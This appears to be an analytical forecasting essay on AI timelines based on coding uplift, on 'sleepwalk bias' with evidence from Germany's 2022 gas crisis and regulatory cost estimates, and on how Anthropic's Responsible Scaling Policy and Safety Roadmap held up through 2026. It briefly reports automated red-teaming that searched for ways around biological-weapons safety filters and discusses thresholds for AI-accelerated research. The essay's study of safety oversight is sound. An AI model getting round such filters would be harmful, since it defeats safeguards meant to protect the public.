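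The current uplift matters much more, and estimates of it differ. The AI Futures Project reports that a METR study measured 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, employees' own estimates had a geometric mean of 4x. Employees may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the two studies covered different people and work. The table shows how long it would take to reach 20x from each starting point, using Kokotajlo's doubling time and the faster one derived from Anthropic's surveys.

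| Current uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Wait at 5 months each | Wait at 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR, low end | 8.9 | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2x | METR, high end | 6.6 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4x | Anthropic employees | 2.7 | 13 months | 9 months |

The dates range from May 2027 to spring 2030. The low end is probably too pessimistic as a starting point for August 2026, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

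The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 25% to 300%, and doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model that was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. They argue that employees' optimism would distort the growth rate only if that optimism had increased. If employees always reported twice the true extra speed, for example, the real uplift would have risen from 1.125x to 2.5x, still a twelvefold gain in extra speed. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the apparent growth may come from comparing different groups and averages.

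A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that multiplying a programmer's output gives zero if there is no programmer. One of its authors replied in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site that AI is gradually taking over the work and will eventually do all of it, so uplift is a valid sign of how close that point is. Whether uplift is a valid sign depends on the last tasks being automatable soon after the others. If AI does 95% of the coding work instantly and people must do the remaining 5%, the engineers are 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's target, but the company still can't lay them off.

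Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. Lifland also saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs. Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, thought the full model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

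### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In August, the authors also clarified that their dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier supporting documents implied an allowance for other causes of delay, such as government intervention, but some of the authors had explicitly assumed none. The new forecasts are therefore conditional and leave out regulation and voluntary pauses such as those OpenAI made in 2026.

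Dates that assume no slowdown are easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster's median for the automated coder is May 2028 without a slowdown, and she expects safety measures to delay it by a year. Her median for its actual arrival is then May 2029. If it arrives in May 2029, anyone judging her original forecast must first estimate how much delay the measures caused.

The pace comparison has no such condition because it measures what happened, including any delays. When Kokotajlo extends the 75% pace to predict an automated coder in mid-2027, he assumes that future delays will slow progress about as much as past ones did. A longer pause would make that assumption false, and neither the pace comparison nor the uplift model estimates how likely such a pause is.

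## Why forecasts leave out adaptation: evidence from outside AI

The AI Futures Project says that its dates for the automated coder assume no slowdown. Many forecasts of disaster rest on a similar but unstated assumption that people will carry on as before while the danger grows. The record outside AI is longer, and in a few cases economists have measured both what forecasters expected and how people responded.

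### Schubert's argument

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasts of disaster are too pessimistic on average. His first premise is that people who see a disaster coming often work hard and inventively to prevent it. His second is that forecasters tend to leave this out, partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to break it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and forecasts that the world would run short of resources. The argument needs both premises, because people's efforts would not make the forecasts wrong if forecasters already allowed for them.

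Schubert also thinks that forecasters confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the forecaster would bet on, and a warning is what she expects if nobody takes appropriate action. A simple formula connects them:

P(harm) = a × P(harm if people act) + (1 − a) × P(harm if they do not)

Suppose a, the probability that people act, is 0.8, and the chance of harm is 5% if they act and 60% if they don't. A forecaster making a prediction would then give 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, but if she were giving a warning, she would say 60%, the chance of harm if people don't act. Anyone who later treated the warning as a prediction would conclude that she had exaggerated the danger almost fourfold, even if all three of her estimates were right.

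Allowing for action doesn't always make the predicted risk small. If people are only 50% likely to act, the prediction rises to about 33%. If they are 80% likely to act but their efforts only cut the risk to 30%, the prediction is 36%. A forecaster therefore has to judge both how likely people are to respond and how well their response will work.

A forecast can also affect whether people act. According to Schubert, a warning about what will happen if nobody acts may move few people, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A prediction that disaster will happen is more alarming, which may be why people make such predictions. The prediction is self-defeating if the alarm leads people to prevent the disaster. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes this dilemma among climate scientists, who worry that allowing for future emissions cuts in a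 forecast would weaken the concern that drives those cuts.

Suppose the risk is 60% without action and 5% with it, and the chance of action equals 20% plus whatever risk the forecaster announces. If she announces 60%, the chance of action is 80% and the actual risk is 16%. If she announces 16%, the chance of action is 36% and the risk is 40%. A forecast of about 32% would be correct, because it leads to a risk of about 32%. A reader of the essay pointed out that a correct forecast like this always exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. There may be none if the response is abrupt. For example, if a government acts only on announced risks above 30%, any forecast above 30% leads to a risk of 5% and any other forecast leads to 60%, so no forecast is correct.

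The essay recommends publishing the conditional figures, 5% and 60%, which can both be accurate however people respond. It also suggests that some disagreement about AI risk arises because forecasters assume different responses from companies and governments without saying so.

Schubert treats sleepwalk bias as one consideration among several, and he doesn't claim that people always avert disaster. He says that those who study threats to humanity's survival may have already corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He also warns that an optimistic forecast can turn out wrong because it persuades people to relax. His argument doesn't establish how large the bias is, and estimating that requires cases with numbers.

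### The German gas debate

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55% of its gas from Russia, and Germans began to argue about how much ending those imports would cost. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6 to 12%. On 7 March, a group of economists that included Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick predicted a fall of 1 to 3% in the first year. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that such use of mathematical models was irresponsible.

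Germany kept buying the gas, but Russia began to cut deliveries sharply in June and stopped the flow through the main pipeline on 31 August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reviews what followed. German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. A loss of 12% would fit these figures only if the economy would otherwise have grown by roughly 12%, which is far too high to be plausible. The prediction of a 1 to 3% loss is harder to check, because nobody can observe the German economy without the cut-off. The evidence therefore refutes the highest forecasts more firmly than it confirms the low one, which two of the three reviewers had helped to write.

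Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Some glassmakers switched their furnaces to fuel oil, and companies could import products that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. Many people had feared that a shortage of glass would lead to a shortage of bottles and then of medicine, but Moll and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial chain reaction of this kind.

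Their simplest model shows why a little flexibility matters so much. If all other inputs stay the same, it can be written as

Y = [α × g^(−r) + (1 − α)]^(−1/r), with r = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is output as a share of its former level, g is the share of gas still available and α is the weight of gas in production, about 1%. The elasticity σ measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. If replacement is impossible (σ = 0), a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20%. If σ is 0.05, then r is 19 and Y is 0.973, so the same cut reduces output by only 2.7%. A forecaster who treats replacement as impossible when it is almost impossible therefore predicts a loss more than seven times as large as the actual one.

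Industry leaders may have made this mistake because they knew their own plants well. Moll and colleagues explain that a single production process may have almost no flexibility, while the whole economy has many ways to work around that. Companies that relied on Russian gas also had an interest in making the government afraid to impose an embargo. Nobody doubted that firms would try to adapt. The dispute was about how much harm would remain if they did, which is the 5% in the formula for P(harm), not the 0.8.

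The adaptation had costs that GDP doesn't measure. Expensive imported gas makes consumers poorer even if output holds up, and German real wages fell sharply in 2022. Mild weather could explain part of the drop in gas use, but one study that Moll and colleagues cite estimated that use in the second half of 2022 was 23% below normal for the temperature.

Critics of an early embargo argued that Germany got through the winter only because it had five more months to fill its stores. Moll and colleagues calculate that the stores were about 65% full at the end of the winter and would still have been about 25% full if imports had stopped in March, assuming the same consumption.

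Government policy helped too. According to Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), a summary of the review, Germany made monthly payments based on past consumption instead of capping gas prices. A household that turned down its heating still received the payment, so it saved the full price of the gas it didn't use. Forecasters in March 2022 could not have counted on this policy.

### What regulations turned out to cost

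Regulation provides better evidence of a general tendency than a single case does, because US agencies have to estimate the costs of major rules in advance and researchers have sometimes checked those estimates afterwards. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared regulators' estimates with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least 14 of the 17 errors would be overestimates less than 1% of the time.

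*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version with 25 rules, describes some of the adaptation that forecasters missed. One estimate was that a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force US farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Once the limit was official, farmers took steps to soften its effect and had to destroy only three cows. For a 1990 law on sulphur dioxide from power stations, analysts assumed that scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, would remove 80 to 85% of the pollutant. Typical scrubbers removed about 95%.

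Adaptation explains only some of the overestimates. In the earlier version, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had planned for four of the 12 rules whose total cost proved lower than expected. Spending on a rule about coke ovens was far below the forecast mainly because companies did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues note that incomplete compliance reduces a rule's benefits as well as its cost. Agencies also sometimes estimated the maximum cost on purpose, or relaxed a rule without updating the estimate. Companies tend to complain when an estimate is too low but have little reason to when it is too high, so agencies correct more of the underestimates.

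The evidence is more mixed for the cost of each unit of pollution removed. At the two main US agencies in the study, overestimates were about as common as underestimates. But the estimates were consistently too high for rules that used fees or tradable permits, which let companies decide how to cut pollution. A failure to foresee adaptation should matter most for these rules, though the sample included only eight of them.

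Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, provide more direct evidence that forecasters misjudge behaviour. They reviewed 28 studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. For 10 of the rules, companies complied in ways the agency hadn't expected. Some paper mills made less bleached paper, so they needed less equipment to clean up after bleaching. The agency also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet a new standard, but they rebuilt only 6% of them, perhaps to put off the expense. People adapt to rules as well as to dangers, and the changes that save a company money may not reduce pollution.

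Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, objects that estimates can be too high most of the time without being biased. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $50 million and a 10% chance of costing $550 million. An estimate of $100 million, the average, is unbiased but will be too high nine times out of ten. Simpson's own examples are less extreme, with about 59% of outcomes below the average. That much skew probably isn't enough to explain the results of Harrington and colleagues. If each error had a 60% chance of being an overestimate, 14 or more overestimates out of 17 errors would occur only about 5% of the time.

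Other samples are less lopsided, though. Simpson summarises a 2005 review by the US Office of Management and Budget, which took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, and a small British study from 2006:

| Study | Rules | Cost estimate too high | Too low | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues (2000) | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget (2005) | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
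| British study (2006) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Simpson also tested 18 rules that had total cost figures from both before and after the rule, and could not detect any bias, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one. Individual estimates ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times it. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation*, which adds 34 comparisons, finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. A forecaster who lowered only the cost estimates would therefore make regulation look better than it is.

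Harrington and colleagues note that governments usually underestimate the cost of public works. This is puzzling, because if new technology makes regulation much cheaper than expected, it should do the same for public works. One difference is that an agency and its contractors both benefit from a low estimate, while companies facing a new rule object to one. The direction of the error may therefore depend partly on who wants a high forecast. The studies show fairly clearly that forecasters fail to foresee how people will respond, but they are weaker evidence that this makes forecasts too pessimistic.

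### Averted disasters and false alarms

Schubert's examples may be selective, since people who look for averted disasters will find them. One reader replied that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which is hard to gather. Another reader, commenting on a similar list by the cartoonist Scott Adams, asked how many of the disasters would really have happened.

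A predicted disaster may fail to arrive for two reasons. If a forecaster announced a 60% risk, people may have acted and prevented the harm, or the risk may have been only 5% even without any action. Sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster, explains the first error, while the second is an ordinary overestimate of the danger.

Y2K, one of Schubert's examples, shows how hard it is to tell whether adaptation prevented a disaster or the danger was overstated. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts feared that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and there were few serious failures. Some people credit the repairs. Others point out that countries that did much less also had few problems, although those countries may have depended less on computers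 or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Nobody can rerun the new year with unrepaired software, so Y2K is weak evidence for either side. The gas case is stronger because economists could measure the adaptation as well as the absence of a collapse.

Some famous failed predictions may have been warnings about what would happen under certain conditions. Adams lists Thomas Malthus as having predicted that the world would run out of food. A reader objected that Malthus had said this would happen if population grew without limit, which it has not done.

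### When people fail to act

Replies to Schubert also listed disasters that people failed to avert. Diplomats had more than a month to resolve the crisis that led to the First World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 although its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. According to one reply, traders felt free to be reckless before the 2008 financial crisis because they trusted the authorities to prevent recessions. If that is right, confidence that somebody would adapt made the crisis more likely.

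Schubert claims only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens, and these cases don't refute that. But forecasters also make the opposite error. Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated climate technology, and AI Digest's respondents overestimated how worried the public would become about technology.

People often reconcile the two sets of cases by saying that adaptation works when a danger is slow, visible and cheap to fix. The gas crisis supports the claim about visibility. In 2021, Russia withheld almost 20% of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe, but figures on gas flows were hard to obtain, few people noticed, and policymakers felt little urgency. When Russia openly cut the supply in 2022, firms and households responded within months.

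That response also shows that a danger doesn't have to be slow for people to respond in time. Slowness doesn't guarantee a remedy either, since climate change has continued through decades of warnings. It matters more whether there is enough time to carry out the remedy. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, which was long enough to fill its lifeboats but not to build the additional ones it needed.

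The expected cost of a remedy is a poor guide to which dangers people will overcome, because forecasters get that cost wrong. The limit on hexachlorobenzene looked ruinous when it was expected to affect 17,000 cattle, but it affected only three. In hindsight, the dangers that people overcame look like the ones that were cheap to fix. Remedies can also disappoint. When US regulators limited workers' exposure to lead, they expected companies to adopt new smelting technology, but it never took hold. Companies relied mainly on protective gear instead, and lead levels in the air of their plants were still very high years later.

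The reply also leaves out who pays for the remedy and who benefits. A German factory that used less gas kept the savings, whereas a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost and shares the benefit with everyone. After the replies, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: conflict and free-riding, a danger that arrives too fast, is hard to observe, or seems less pressing than immediate concerns, and a problem that proves technically harder than people thought. He guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between situations where these conditions hold and situations where they don't. If so, lowering every forecast of disaster by the same amount would make some of them less accurate.

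### Rivals and short development cycles

AI developers compete closely and release new systems every few months, so some of these conditions favour adaptation and others work against it. A developer has good reason to fix a fault that drives away its own customers, much as the German factory had reason to save gas. It has less reason to delay a release over a danger that falls mostly on outsiders, because it bears the cost of the delay while its rivals may gain customers. Outsiders may also be unaware of the danger if the evidence comes from the company's internal tests.

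Competition can encourage precautions when they are also good for business. Harrington and colleagues describe how US textile mills modernised to meet foreign competition, which also let them control harmful cotton dust more cheaply than regulators had expected. The chemical company du Pont owned patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the end of CFCs as a chance to gain market share.

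Short development cycles give developers frequent chances to apply a remedy they already have, but leave less time to invent one. Industry worked intensively on alternatives to CFCs during the two years US regulators spent preparing their rule. Harrington and colleagues think costs would probably have been closer to the original estimates if a rule like this had taken effect at once. At the pace of Anthropic's last two Opus releases before March 2026, a remedy that took two years to develop would arrive almost ten releases after work on it began.

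A forecaster can allow for these differences by choosing separate values for each danger. For a fault that hurts a developer's own customers, the earlier figures of an 80% chance of action and a 16% risk of harm might be reasonable. For a danger that a developer can reduce only by falling behind its rivals, she might put the chance of action at 40% and expect a hurried remedy to leave a 20% risk. If the risk without action is still 60%, she predicts an overall risk of 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%.

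## Anthropic's safety policy as a forecast of the industry, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a leading AI company, partly in the hope that rivals would compete on safety as well as speed. The policy was based on expectations about how Anthropic, its rivals and governments would behave, and by 2026 there was enough evidence to judge how accurate those expectations were.

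### The policy and its expectations

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It requires filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover.

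In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3 of the policy with a review of the earlier ones. It listed four ways in which it had hoped the policy would reduce risk, and each implies a prediction:

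- Anthropic would work faster on safeguards, because it couldn't launch new models without them.
- Other companies would adopt similar policies, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top".
- Models crossing the thresholds would help create agreement about how dangerous AI had become.
- Governments would see the danger by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

None of these predictions had a date or a probability, and Anthropic wrote this list after it knew the outcomes. A forecaster in 2023 could have made them gradable by asking, for example, whether at least three rivals would publish a similar policy within two years.

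| Expectation | Anthropic's verdict, February 2026 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work on safeguards | Success | ASL-3 took effect in May 2025, in a slightly narrower form |
| Imitation by rivals | Success | 11 other companies have similar frameworks |
| Agreement about risk | Mostly failed | A dispute in November 2026 over whether models had crossed a threshold |
| Timely government action | Slow | Some laws require companies to publish frameworks |

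### Safeguards and imitation

Anthropic says the policy led it to build the filters it needed to meet ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025. Nobody can know what it would have built without the policy, and building filters is easier than making them withstand attackers. But the company did what it had said it would do, at what it called a reasonable cost.

Anthropic also changed its policy in two ways that may have been sensible but made it easier to comply with. The security standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier, in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days past the policy's three-month limit. It extended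 the limit to six months so that its teams wouldn't have to rush.

The prediction about rivals was the most accurate. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since done so. It adds that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

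Rivals may also copy Anthropic's practices because of hiring. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, almost without fail, though his account is hard to check from outside. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suggests that candidates may cite such a practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. The practice that spread most visibly was publishing a framework, and a rival can copy the format while setting looser thresholds.

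### Thresholds and governments

Anthropic had expected thresholds to give clear warnings, but found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials end.

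A dispute later in 2026 supports this verdict. Version 3 set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic had to clarify that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

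*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, wrote that the model had probably not met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research. But almost four months passed between mid-July and 10 November. At the pace METR reported that month, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in less time.

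Governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, so its error was the opposite of sleepwalk bias. Anthropic wrote in February that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth and safety had gained little traction in the US federal government. State laws do require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets these requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in the policy is not automatically a legal duty. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding rules on models used inside the company.

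### The commitment to pause

Version 3 removed the commitment to pause, but Anthropic had been widening the exceptions to it since 2024. The table follows Williams and Freund's account and the passages thezvi quotes.

| Version | Commitment | When Anthropic could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
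| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | If a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards; no commitment to pause | Stronger safeguards depend on rivals adopting them or on Anthropic having a clear lead |

Under the second version, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same. For example, Anthropic used to require defences against theft by state-backed hackers for its future models, and now recommends them to the whole industry instead. It didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. It also promised to make a serious effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

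Version 3 also introduced public Risk Reports and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use. The Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. That statement can't be graded, because it is consistent with both pausing and not pausing.

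By 8 July, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the ninth version in less than three years. A forecast that the current version would still be in force a year later would have been right only if made in the policy's first four weeks. But most revisions were minor, and the commitment to pause lasted 29 months. For safety practice, it therefore makes more sense to forecast whether a particular commitment will last than whether the document will change.

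### The part competition played

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and less responsible companies would take the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

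Another reason Anthropic gave was that RAND considers its own highest level of security currently impossible and thinks companies would probably need government help to reach it. Anthropic also thought the old policy had given it a bad incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Both reasons are partly about competition. A company without rivals could stop for years to build the safeguards, and it would have less reason to hide that it needed them. The safeguards were technically difficult regardless of competition, but a company with rivals risked falling behind while it waited for them.

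Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, said that staff could see preliminary discussion of something like version 3 of the policy as early as January 2025. Outsiders forecasting whether the commitment would last lacked this information for 13 months.

### For and against the change

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3 but came to see it more favourably. They consider three options for Anthropic if it couldn't provide the safeguards. It could keep its commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception for careless rivals, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company won't follow in practice.

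If the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, Anthropic should be more willing to admit this under the new one. Its announcement of 10 November fits that prediction, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic had other reasons to make it. METR had published its review five days earlier, and the announcement was part of a filing for a share sale, in which a company must disclose important facts to investors.

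The main objection is that breaking a promise makes later promises less valuable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to thezvi, people relied on the commitment, and the prospect of their anger enforced it. Williams and Freund agree that deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have brought Anthropic more scrutiny under the old policy. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but defends the release.

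Rivals may also use the change as an excuse to drop their own commitments. Many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic calls its old commitments unrealistic, they can say the same about theirs. Williams and Freund worry that some will drop commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

How much the change matters depends largely on how likely Anthropic was to pause under the old policy. If the commitment would have raised the chance of a pause at a dangerous moment from 5% to 10%, removing it does little harm, and the gain in honesty may outweigh that harm. If it would have raised the chance from 5% to 60%, no report could easily make up for the loss. Williams and Freund thought a pause was already unlikely, which is partly why the change worries them less than it worries others.

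A company can also pause without having promised to. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times).

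### Did the sceptics foresee it?

Several critics said version 3 proved them right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had called the policy empty, asked people to learn from how often his cynicism had been correct. He said that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had always broken promises to do something expensive for safety later, with one partial exception. thezvi concluded that those who had predicted the commitments wouldn't hold deserved credit.

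The critics whom thezvi quotes deserve some credit for their predictions. Anthropic dropped its most important commitment, and competitive pressure was a main reason, as they had said it would be. But none of the quoted claims includes a date and a probability from before the change. "There is a 60% chance that Anthropic will remove its commitment to pause before March 2026" would have been a forecast that someone could score. "Companies break their promises" has no deadline, so it can't be scored as wrong while a company could still break its promise.

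Yudkowsky's method of keeping score also tends to favour the cynic. He asked people to count only final outcomes, not promises that could still be broken. That means a broken promise counts immediately, while a kept one remains open because the company can always break it later. He also called the policy empty, which was partly wrong if Anthropic is right that the policy led it to build the ASL-3 safeguards and led rivals to publish frameworks.

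A prediction market came closest to a proper test. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had said there was a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force the company to pause. Habryka set up a market on the question, and by April 2026 its price implied a chance of about 0%. Anthropic had already removed the commitment by then, so the low price doesn't show that traders foresaw the outcome. Prices from 2024 or 2025 would be better evidence, but they still wouldn't directly measure whether traders expected Anthropic to keep the commitment, since it could have done so without ever needing to pause.

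After the change, thezvi predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of their safeguards, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Anthropic's delays in November show why such a promise needs resolution criteria. It's unclear whether six weeks counts as "extended", and outsiders can't easily tell what the delay cost.

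### The Roadmap as a forecast of safety practice

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is much closer to a set of forecasts that can be graded. For most of the original goals, Anthropic gave a target date and described its confidence as high or moderate. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) logs each change to the Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording. The table shows where the goals stood in late November 2026.

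| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Declared achieved on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| First phase of a trial of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared achieved on 8 July |
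| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Automate the search for ways around safety filters | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |
| Publish a proposal on independent evaluators inside companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
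| Automate investigations of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep and analyse central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security in many areas at once | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Seven goals have results. Anthropic achieved four on time or within a day of the target date, and declared the policy proposals achieved a week after their target date. The security trial took four and a half months longer than first planned. Anthropic retired the goal about Claude's constitution, its published account of how the model should behave.

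The two goals that Anthropic declared achieved in April were only first steps, and meeting them wasn't evidence that its models had become safer. For one, it had selected and begun two security projects. For the other, it had written a report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The report was meant to lead to a new goal, but in May Anthropic decided not to set one. It said that it was already working on a major data retention project and that another deadline wouldn't help.

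The goal on safety filters had a more demanding test. Anthropic compared an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters with outsiders competing for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the outsiders. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching this goal but finished almost three months early.

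The delayed and retired goals are harder to judge. Anthropic postponed the security trial ten days before it was due so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It later built prototypes of the computer systems but did not focus on the physical security in the original plan. For the constitution goal, it tested its arguments for the model's safety less extensively than intended. It also stopped routine checks of a sample of its training data because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. These may have been good decisions, but a forecaster should still count the security trial as late and the constitution goal as not fully achieved. Otherwise, a company could avoid every miss by changing the goal.

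Anthropic chose goals that it considered ambitious but achievable, so its success rate is weak evidence about harder safety problems. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to keep secret, which they compare to a student grading his own homework.

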